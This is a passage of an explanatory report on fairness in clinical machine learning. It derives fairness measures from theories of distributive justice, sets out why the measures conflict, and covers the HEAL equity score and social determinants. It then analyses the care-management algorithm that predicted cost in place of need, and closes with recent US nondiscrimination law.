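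The respondents also defined fairness in their own words. Most wrote about equal treatment, protected characteristics such as race and sex, or fair outcomes. Only five of the 73 defined it in terms of equity and disparities, the idea closest to social justice. The sample was small, and Altamirano and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. But people with no interest in fairness were probably less likely to answer the survey, so awareness among Dutch researchers as a whole may be even lower.

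## Deriving fairness measures from theories of distributive justice

A hospital that accepts social justice as its standard may still not know which fairness measures to calculate. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) takes three options from distributive justice. A model can lead to equal outcomes for different groups, perform equally well for them, or give them equal shares of a resource.

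### Outcomes, performance and allocation

Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal outcomes the most important. The weak form of equal outcomes requires that the groups benefit about equally from the model. The stronger form also requires that the model narrow any existing gap in health. A model that adds one year to the life expectancy of two groups, one at 70 years and the other at 80, satisfies the weak form but leaves the gap at ten years. However, outcomes are hard to predict, while developers can check performance and allocation before anyone uses the model.

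Which measure of performance should be equal across groups depends on which errors do the most harm. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that warns hospital staff which patients will need intensive care within six hours. If it misses a larger share of deteriorating patients among Black patients than among others, the hospital should want equal sensitivity. Where a false alarm leads to a needless biopsy, equal false positive rates matter more. If alerts about Black patients are more often wrong, staff may learn to ignore them, which is a reason to want equal positive predictive value. These goals can conflict. For example, lowering the alert threshold for Black patients raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms, which can make staff pay less attention to alerts.

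Equal allocation, or statistical parity, means flagging the same share of each group, sometimes adjusted for differences in illness. It disregards accuracy, which makes sense when recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination. Suppose doctors sent too few Black women with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine and treat the heart's arteries. A model that reproduces those decisions will look accurate and keep sending too few. Equal allocation would correct this, but it could also send some women for a procedure they don't need.

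Data scientists at University of Chicago Medicine planned to predict which patients could go home soonest and allocate case managers to help them avoid delays. Patients from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so even accurate predictions could have steered case managers towards richer, mostly white patients. The data scientists worked with the hospital's diversity and equity committee to identify the problem.

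Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal outcomes either. The treatment may work less well in one group, or doctors may make up for a model's weakness by watching some patients more closely. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of 23 studies, adds that a model can perform similarly for every group and still worsen inequality if only well-resourced academic hospitals have it.

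### Four choices behind a measure

Rajkomar and colleagues leave the choice among these options to clinical and ethical judgement. Baumann and colleagues break that judgement into four parts: what counts as a benefit, who has a claim to it, which groups to compare and which pattern of distribution to require.

To describe the benefit, let d be 1 if the model flags a patient and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Each of the four combinations gets a value, w, which is negative for a harm. The benefit to a patient is

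u = w₁₁·d·y + w₁₀·d·(1 − y) + w₀₁·(1 − d)·y + w₀₀·(1 − d)·(1 − y)

For any one patient, three of the four terms are zero, so the formula reduces to the value that applies. For example, w₀₁ is the value of being ill and not being flagged.

Next, one chooses who has a claim to the benefit, which might be everyone or only people with the disease. One then computes the average benefit among the claimants in each group and applies a distributive pattern, such as equality, to the averages.

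Equal sensitivity is a special case. Let being flagged be worth 1 and not being flagged 0, and let the claimants be the sick. The average benefit in group a is then

E(U | Y = 1, A = a) = 1 × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) + 0 × P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

The average benefit in a group is the model's sensitivity in that group. If the model flags 80 of 100 sick people in the group, the average benefit is 0.8. Requiring equal average benefit across groups therefore means requiring equal sensitivity. Other choices lead to other common fairness measures.

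| Who has a claim | What counts as the benefit | Average benefit in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Being flagged | Share of the group flagged |
| People with the disease | Being flagged | Sensitivity |
| People without the disease | Not being flagged | 1 minus the false positive rate |
| People the model flags | Having the disease, so that the flag is correct | Positive predictive value |

Writing a measure this way exposes its assumptions. Equal sensitivity assumes that a flag is worth the same to every sick patient, and that effects on healthy people don't matter. Suppose 90% of flagged patients in one group reach a specialist, but only 60% do in another, where many patients have no transport. With a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, 72% of sick people in the first group see a specialist and 48% in the second. Baumann and colleagues allow the values to differ between groups, so a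 developer can set w₁₁ at 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The model can't raise the second group to 72%, because even if it flagged every sick person there, only 60% would reach a specialist. The hospital therefore needs to arrange transport.

### Replacing equality with another pattern

All the standard measures require equality. Baumann and colleagues also apply maximin, priority and sufficiency to the same group averages. Under priority, the hospital maximises k × (average of the worst-off group) + (average of the better-off group), where k is greater than 1.

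In Baumann and colleagues' example, a hospital uses a model to choose cancer patients for a new drug. The drug cures the cancer, but some patients have serious side effects. They measure the harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to the loss of one year of full health. Untreated patients lose 0.4, treated patients with side effects lose 0.8, and treated patients without side effects lose nothing. Treatment therefore lowers a patient's expected loss only if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Minority patients are less likely to avoid side effects because the drug's trials did not represent them properly.

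Suppose the majority and minority groups each have 100 patients. Sixty patients in the majority group and 20 in the minority group have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects. Everyone else has a 30% chance. The hospital treats the patients with the best chances first.

| Rule | Average loss, majority | Average loss, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients likely to gain (60 and 20) | 0.256 | 0.352 |
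| Treat 40 in each group | 0.304 | 0.384 |
| Treat 20 in each group | 0.352 | 0.352 |

If the benefit is getting the drug, equality permits the second and third rules, although the second leaves both groups in worse health than the first. If the benefit is health, equality selects the third rule, which denies 40 majority patients a useful treatment and helps nobody. Under maximin, the first and third rules tie because the worst-off group loses 0.352 in both. Priority selects the first rule, whatever extra weight the worse-off group receives. Sufficiency permits the first and third rules if an average loss of 0.36 is acceptable, but none of the rules if the limit is 0.35.

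No pattern gets the minority's loss below 0.352, because the first rule already selects exactly the minority patients who can expect to gain. The rest of the minority's disadvantage comes from earlier research on the drug, and a rule for selecting patients can't correct it.

### Why equal measures conflict

A hospital might try to avoid choosing between fairness measures by making them all equal across groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 50% in two groups of 1,000 people each. The disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

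| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

A positive predictive value of 50% means one false alarm for every correct flag, which fixes the third row. The false positive rates follow from the counts, and they have to differ. If p is the share of people with the disease, then in general

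false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV)/PPV × p/(1 − p)

where PPV is the positive predictive value. When the first two factors are equal across groups but p isn't, the false positive rates can match only if the model raises no false alarms or finds no disease at all. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% at the same sensitivity would lower its positive predictive value to 31%. Shares flagged differ too, at 32% in A and 16% in B. Even a perfect model would flag 20% of one group and 10% of the other.

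This conflict became well known through a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Rajkomar and colleagues recount that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The model's builders answered that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups.

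Rajkomar and colleagues believe that hospitals can satisfactorily achieve the kinds of fairness they want. That is reasonable when the groups' disease rates are close. With rates of 11% and 10%, the false positive rates in the example would be 9.9% and 8.9%. When disease rates are far apart, the hospital has to decide whether equal treatment matters more for sick, flagged or healthy people. With the example's original rates, equal sensitivity and positive predictive value treat sick people and flagged people equally across groups, but healthy people in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm.

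Fairness can also conflict with the hospital's other goals, such as treating as many sick people as it can afford. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied the decision rules under which neither goal can improve without a loss to the other. They proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, these rules apply a separate risk threshold to each group, however developers build the system. In one of their examples, a model ended up with different thresholds for the groups even though it had no access to group membership.

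Sometimes the best rule selects people below a threshold, so people at lower risk get the benefit before those at higher risk. Suppose some patients in group A have a 90% risk and others 50%, while everyone in group B has a 50% risk. If the hospital flags anyone in B, it can equalise positive predictive value between the groups only by flagging the 50% patients in A and passing over those at 90%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases in which a fairness requirement makes some subgroups significantly worse off. A hospital that adopts such a requirement should check which patients it excludes.

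### Favouring groups with worse health

The standard measures ignore how healthy each group already is. Researchers at Google developed a test that takes this into account. Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model for skin disease in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)* to see whether the model performed better for groups with worse health.

*HEAL* (Schaekermann and Horn, 2024) describes a four-step assessment. The assessors choose the groups and a measure of performance, find out how healthy each group is, measure the model's performance in each group, and estimate how likely the model is to perform better for groups with worse health. For the last step, they rank the groups by health and by performance and calculate how closely one ranking reverses the other. They repeat this on many random resamples of the test cases. The HEAL score is the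 share of resamples in which worse health goes with better performance.

The model uses three photographs, demographic information and a short medical history to rank the most likely of 288 skin conditions. The researchers tested it on 5,420 cases from patients aged 20 or older in US primary care and Australian skin cancer clinics. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three conditions included the diagnosis favoured by a panel of three dermatologists.

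| Groups compared | Conditions | Measure of poor health | HEAL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | All | Years of life lost | 80.5% |
| Sex | All | DALYs | 92.1% |
| Age | All | DALYs | 0.0% |
| Age | Skin cancers | DALYs | 73.8% |

The worst result was for age. People over 70 have the poorest health from skin conditions other than cancer, yet the model did not perform better for them.

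Here, a group is "worse off" if it loses more healthy life, or more years of life, to the conditions the model covers, whether or not it is poor or faces discrimination. A wealthy group with fair skin could therefore count as worse off because of skin cancer. In the comparison by race, the researchers counted only years lost to early death, so severe eczema, which causes years of discomfort but rarely kills, would count for very little. Powers and Faden would consider the groups' other disadvantages before deciding which had the more urgent claim.

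The score also measures confidence in a ranking, not the size of any difference. With only two sexes to compare, 92.1% means the model did better for the less healthy sex in about 92 of every 100 resamples. Given enough test cases, even an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point would produce a score close to 100%.

Developers could even raise the score by making the model worse. In Schaekermann and Horn's example, two models are both right 75% of the time for the less healthy group, but one is right 70% of the time for the healthier group and the other 80%. The first gets the higher HEAL score, although it is no better for either group. They therefore recommend using the score only with a rule that no group's performance may fall. They also say the score can't show whether a model will reduce health inequalities, because that depends on the care patients receive before and after the model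 is used.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend models that perform better for disadvantaged groups, which they call affirmative algorithms. They accept that the decisions are unfair by standard measures, but deny that fairness in this sense is the right thing to judge. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) is more cautious, holding that gaps favouring disadvantaged patients also need ethical scrutiny, though not all gaps are equally important. Whether a gap is defensible depends heavily on the alternatives. A model that finds 90% of cases in the less healthy group and 85% in the other is easy to defend if the alternative finds 85% in both, but not if the alternative finds 90% in both.

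### Group averages and individual claims

Most theories of distributive justice concern what each person should get, while all these measures average over groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who had all worked on the framework with Baumann, argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) that group measures therefore can't test whether a theory of justice is satisfied. Since no real system gives everyone exactly what a theory requires, one has to check both how far people fall short overall and whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Group fairness measures do only the second. A hospital that chose patients for surgery by lottery would pass a test of group fairness, even though many people who needed surgery would go without.

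Averages can also mislead about which group is worse off. Suppose patients need ten hours of home nursing a week to live safely. In one group, 95% get ten hours and 5% get none, for an average of 9.5. In another, 95% get nine hours and 5% get 40, for an average of about 10.6. Under Baumann and colleagues' version of sufficiency, only the second group counts as having enough, although 95% of its members get less care than they need.

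Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold, which is 95% in the first group and 5% in the second. For maximin, they would look at the worst-off 5% of individuals, because a group with a high average can include some of the people in greatest need. This partly solves the problem that prioritising a poor group may favour its richer members.

Counting how many people reach a threshold also ignores how far the others fall below it. Hertweck and colleagues justify the count with the example of a medicine that works only if the patient takes a whole pill. Nursing is different, because patients who get no hours are in much more danger than those who get nine. An auditor should therefore look at the size of the shortfalls as well as the number of people below the threshold.

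The hospital must also decide what pattern the shortfalls should follow. If it requires each group to have an equal share of people above the threshold, it could comply by lowering the share in the better-served group. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an alternative, proposed by Brent Mittelstadt and others, in which every group must reach a minimum level. If the minimum is 90%, one group can be at 90% and another at 100%. Someone who sees that gap as a sign of structural injustice will still want equality.

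Some theories are harder to express in this form. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't represent Robert Nozick's theory, in which a distribution is just if people acquired what they have by just means. Powers and Faden's theory is also hard to fit, because the framework gives each outcome a single value and they refuse to combine health, respect and the other elements of well-being into one score. A developer could calculate a separate measure for each element, but would have trouble finding data on respect in hospital records.

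### What caused the gap

In 2022 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh used Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice to criticise the whole approach. According to Hertweck and colleagues, she objects that the measures reduce fairness to a single number and leave out "power structures and social dynamics".

The same gap can have very different causes. Suppose a model detects 80% of heart disease cases in men and 70% in women. The training data may have included too few women, doctors may have recorded women's symptoms less carefully, or the clinics that most of the women attend may lack equipment. Lowering the threshold for women might close the gap, but it would not change how doctors record symptoms or how much money the clinics have.

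Hertweck and colleagues strongly agree, and they warn practitioners not to treat a good result as proof of justice. They limit their work to what a system's data can reveal. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) respond to the related complaint that group measures can't distinguish causes from coincidences by pointing to the framework's restriction to causally relevant groups. The restriction keeps auditors from pursuing chance correlations, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations for the missed heart disease is correct. To find out, auditors would have to examine the records and visit the clinics, and the gap is a good reason to do so.

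### Measuring places as well as people

Kasirzadeh has since helped to propose a more constructive alternative. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers rely too heavily on sensitive attributes such as race and sex, and that they should measure the conditions in which people live, including pollution, school funding and access to care.

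They define a social determinant as a property of a place or institution, rather than a person, that varies between places largely because of social forces. If the property is an average over people, the area's boundaries must not depend on the characteristic being averaged. A postcode doesn't qualify because it is only a label, and a government can't improve it as it can the air or schools within it.

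People with the same sensitive attributes can live in very different conditions. Using 2023 census data from California, Tang and colleagues found that the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. They also studied about 54,000 breast screening records from a US health system that used the same screening guideline everywhere. White women in deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in well-off areas. A comparison by race and sex would have put all these white women in one group.

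Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 screenings in a deprived area. When women had their first screening at the ages typical of well-off areas, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461, about 7%. Some increase was inevitable, because the simulation counted a detection as early whenever the first screening came no later than the start of the cancer. Tang and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the delays.

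They also argue that remedies based only on sensitive attributes can create new injustices. In their mathematical model of college admissions, a quota for minority applicants can set a higher bar for poor majority applicants than for rich minority applicants. This becomes more likely as the gap between rich and poor regions narrows. A hospital that reserved places in a care programme by race might have the same problem. But the model assumes that race makes no difference to preparation among applicants from the same region, so it leaves out discrimination within a school or, by analogy, within a clinic.

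Tang and colleagues argue that area deprivation is more than another attribute by which to sort people, because it describes a condition that people of different races share and that policy can change. This is an advantage when deciding what to do. They propose "social determinant parity", which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation or access to services. In Baumann and colleagues' terms, this changes the groups but keeps the pattern of equality. If disease is more common in deprived areas, equal sensitivity and equal positive predictive value will still produce unequal false positive rates.

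Another objection is that studies of the causal effects of race already capture the effects of neighbourhoods. Tang and colleagues reply that estimating the effect of race doesn't show what would happen if a city opened a clinic. This is convincing, but it supports adding social determinants to an audit rather than dropping race. If doctors treat Black and white patients from the same street differently, a comparison between neighbourhoods may miss it.

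Few teams measure either. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that 105 did not mention equity. Only eight reported performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status, or tried to reduce bias. One of the eight, by Colacci and colleagues (2025), compared sensitivity and specificity by age, sex, homelessness, neighbourhood socioeconomic status and neighbourhood racial composition.

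## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

Some patients have several chronic illnesses, see many doctors and still end up in the emergency room. American hospitals and insurers offer some of them a place in a high-risk care management programme, which provides dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use prediction software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

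In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Outsiders can usually see only the scores that a commercial algorithm produces. The researchers also had this algorithm's inputs, the quantity it predicted and records of what later happened to the patients, so they could trace the fault to its source.

### How the score selected patients

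The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict the total cost of their care in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

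Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients the programme would help most. That is hard to predict, because nobody can observe how a patient in the programme would have done without it. Health systems therefore assume that people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developer used future cost to measure need.

The developer had sensible reasons for predicting cost. Saving money is one of the programme's aims, and sicker people usually cost more. Insurers already record costs for everyone they cover, whereas no single number captures a person's health. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

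### More illness at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, and their average age was about 51. Many appear in more than one year, so the data cover roughly 100,000 patient-years.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol. Earlier research suggests that the gap in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

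To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures appear in the study's abstract as the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which readers could easily mistake for the proportion of all Black patients who got help.

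The 46.5% figure is best understood as a measure of how far the ranking departed from need, not as a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation only replaces white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient just below the threshold never gets a place. It also relies on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

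The hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144.

As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs but only $1,600 to a Black patient's, because Black patients have more trouble getting treatment. Suppose also that an algorithm predicts everyone's costs perfectly, and that the programme takes patients with a predicted cost of at least $9,000.

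| Chronic conditions | Cost for a white patient | Cost for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,600 |

A white patient qualifies with five conditions, but a Black patient needs six. Among patients with a score of $8,000, the white patients have four conditions and the Black patients have five, which is close to the gap in the real data. More data or a more powerful model would not help, because every prediction of cost is already correct and the mistake is predicting cost in place of need. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

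They give two explanations for the lower spending. Poorer patients face obstacles even when they have insurance, such as a lack of transport or a job that leaves no time for appointments, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Race can also affect care directly. In a trial in Oakland, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more preventive care. The pattern of spending fits both explanations. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which patients often need after earlier care has failed or never happened.

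Kusner and Loftus (2020) discuss this case in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* and note that inaccessible treatment "is, by definition, cheaper". They want developers to draw a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others, including variables missing from the data. A developer who drew an arrow from access to cost would have had to ask whether access differed by race. Many diagrams can fit the same data, so the method depends on someone thinking of access. Kusner and Loftus therefore recommend working with social scientists and with the people whom an algorithm will affect.

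### What an audit could have missed

The algorithm selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients, but not by enough to account for how much sicker they were, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Several ordinary checks would have missed this. Black patients had slightly higher average scores (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540). They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically. If the top 3% is taken from the sample as a whole, the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, so an auditor testing for statistical parity might have concluded that it favoured Black patients.

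A calibration check against cost would have been just as reassuring. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences are only 3% and 4%, so a given score predicted roughly the same cost for both groups. An auditor who treats the proxy outcome as the truth can't detect that the proxy was the wrong choice. To find the problem, the researchers needed a second outcome closer to the programme's purpose, which they could get because they had the hospital's medical records as well as its claims.

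Individual fairness would not necessarily have done better, because it depends on the similarity measure. An accurate cost score would have passed if a regulator had defined similar patients as those with similar expected costs, but failed if the regulator had defined them by illness. In this case, the choice of outcome mattered more than the choice between a group measure and an individual one.

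### Predicting something else

Chen and colleagues treat defining the outcome as a separate stage of development, and this study shows how much can depend on it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only what they predicted. The table shows the share of each quantity that the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
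|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The Black share for total cost is 14.1% rather than 17.7% because the researchers trained their own cost model on this hospital's patients, while the commercial algorithm used national data.)

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, though the patients selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Total cost was a poor choice even for a hospital that only wanted to save money, because care management does not lower every kind of cost. It mostly prevents the crises that send people to the emergency room or into hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A model that directly predicted avoidable costs found more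 of them, and selected more Black patients, than the model that predicted total cost.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected for the scores, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have given 26.9%, and choosing by predicted conditions alone would have given 29.2%.

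With the same number of places, that last rule would also have covered 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% among the patients who enrolled. The simulations leave out some practical limits on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends, so the real gain would probably have been smaller. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor's review will correct a biased score, particularly if the software doesn't show the doctor what the score leaves out.

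After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on data from about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new outcome that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers began working unpaid with the company to include a better outcome in a future version.

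According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The study did not name the algorithm or its developer, so patients could not tell from it whether their hospital used the tool.

### One harm, described for a person and for a group

In the simplified example, two patients each have five chronic conditions. The white patient gets a nurse and extra appointments, and the Black patient doesn't. On the individual-level reading, this is enough to condemn the algorithm, because the hospital treats two patients who need the programme equally in different ways. The objection does not depend on race, because a white patient who lives two hours from the nearest specialist may also be seriously ill and have low costs, and would have the same complaint.

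Even people wary of imposing egalitarian standards could accept it. The strict test for bias that Muralidharan and colleagues propose depends partly on whether an algorithm's users have clearly failed in their responsibilities. In 2015 a hospital could have said it had no reason to suspect the score. A hospital that still selected patients by total cost years after the study would have a much weaker excuse.

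The group-level reading also shows who lost, and roughly how many. The top 3% of the study's patient-years is about 3,000 automatic selections. In the swapping simulation, about 860 of these would go to Black patients instead of white ones. The change in the Black share between the cost model and the chronic-conditions model implies a shift of about 380. Either number is large for one hospital, and many other hospitals used similar tools.

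The loss also fell on patients who were already disadvantaged. Those who had received too little care had low costs, so they got lower scores and less help, which would tend to make their health worse. Powers and Faden consider this kind of compounding disadvantage the most urgent. If the algorithm had instead underestimated the needs of healthy, well-paid people who rarely see a doctor, the statistical error would have been similar but would have mattered much less.

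Without a comparison between groups, the individual complaints might never have been discovered. A patient below the threshold doesn't know that a healthier patient got a place, and neither patient's doctor sees the whole ranking. The average gap showed that something was wrong with thousands of separate decisions, none of which looked suspicious. This supports the modest view of group measures that Nir Eyal defends, in which a gap is evidence of a wrong rather than the wrong itself.

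Principles of distribution that often conflict mostly agree here. If the sickest patients benefit most, which is the premise of the programme, then giving them the places increases the total benefit and helps people who are worse off. Some white patients would lose their places, but only to sicker patients, so no one loses out without someone else benefiting.

### What a better outcome leaves in place

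The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most could be wrong. A nurse may be able to help someone with three chronic conditions far more than someone with eight advanced ones. The number of chronic conditions would then be a better proxy than cost, but still an imperfect measure of how much a patient would benefit. To find out who benefits most, a hospital would have to compare how similar patients do with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

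The count of conditions also comes partly from diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The gap between 4.8 and 3.8 may therefore understate the difference in illness. A model that predicts recorded conditions would repeat some of the original error, especially for patients who have had the least care. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but someone still has to order the test.

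Changing the outcome the algorithm predicts stops it from treating low spending as a sign of good health, but does not close the $1,801 gap in spending or help patients get to a specialist. The programme may improve access for those it enrols, but everyone else has the same doctors, transport and working hours as before. Creary's warning about programmes that depend on unjust conditions applies here, though in its moderate form, because a sick patient who gets a nurse is better off even if the rest of the system stays the same.

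The programme is also very small, with enrolled patients accounting for only 1.3% of the observations in the study. Even the best of the simulated rules would have left more than 92% of active chronic conditions among people outside the programme. A perfectly fair ranking could still fill only the few places that the hospital's budget allows. Powers and Faden would want to know whether the people just below the threshold have enough care, which is a question that cannot be answered by changing the algorithm.

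### What US law requires of hospitals

In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study in an interview for *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), published by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF says the context around the data determines whether an algorithm is useful and fair. The care-management case fits that description well, because the costs were accurate but the same cost could reflect different levels of need in different patients.

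By then, US hospitals had a legal duty that had not existed in this form in 2019. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that includes a section on "patient care decision support tools" (92.210). *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from software to a paper triage flowchart. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* notes that hospitals must also take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination from such tools.

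A score that prompts doctors to consider a patient for a programme seems to qualify. But the duty to look for risks covers tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to examine it. Examining those inputs would not have revealed the racial bias, which came from using cost as the outcome to predict.

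Section 92.210 is still in effect. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

HHS has narrowed a related law much more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme with federal funding. For decades, HHS regulations applied this ban to practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact) as well as to intentional discrimination. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule that ended liability for effects alone. It followed a presidential order and a similar rule from the Department of Justice (2025). Officials may still use statistical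 disparities, but only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination.

LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that HHS made the change without inviting public comment. The department also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. The Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* had already ended individuals' right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so federal enforcement was the main way left to challenge it.

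Under the new rule, the care-management algorithm would be very hard to challenge through Title VI, because it did not use race and the manufacturer's willingness to check the findings and look for a remedy hardly suggests intent. Section 92.210 remains in place, but it is less certain whether it still covers a case like this one. LeadingAge points out that the July changes apply only to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that unintended effects no longer count under Section 1557 either.

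Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS Office for Civil Rights, defended the change by saying that civil rights laws "protect Americans as individuals". HHS also argues that liability for effects encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race. This study gives that concern some support, because a hospital that wanted each group's share of the programme to match its share of patients would have found too many Black patients in it, and might have removed some of the people who needed it most.

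Protecting individuals is a poor reason to ignore effects, because the algorithm treated equally sick individuals differently without anyone intending it. A rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination does not cover that wrong. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) similarly objected to the Justice Department's rule, warning that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify, prevent and remedy. Correcting the algorithm also required no racial balancing. The manufacturer could change the outcome without giving the algorithm anyone's race, and the July rule does not stop a hospital from requesting the same change.

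Other federal requirements on health software have also been eased. In October 2026, HHS finalised a rule that simplifies certification for health record systems and should save $1.5 billion in compliance costs (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). The department scaled back its original proposal considerably before adopting it.

As federal duties shrink, more depends on the hospitals that buy these tools. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges their leaders to set up oversight before using a tool, demand transparency from its vendor, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. Runquist supplies a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses, with a less demanding version for small hospitals and those that serve the poor. A contract could, for instance, require the vendor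 to disclose what its score predicts and to report how sick patients in each group are at the same score. But one hospital has little power over a large vendor, and the hospitals whose patients are most at risk often have the least money for lawyers and analysts. Runquist also notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so hospitals have less guidance when checking for harm to other groups.

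### A different direction in England

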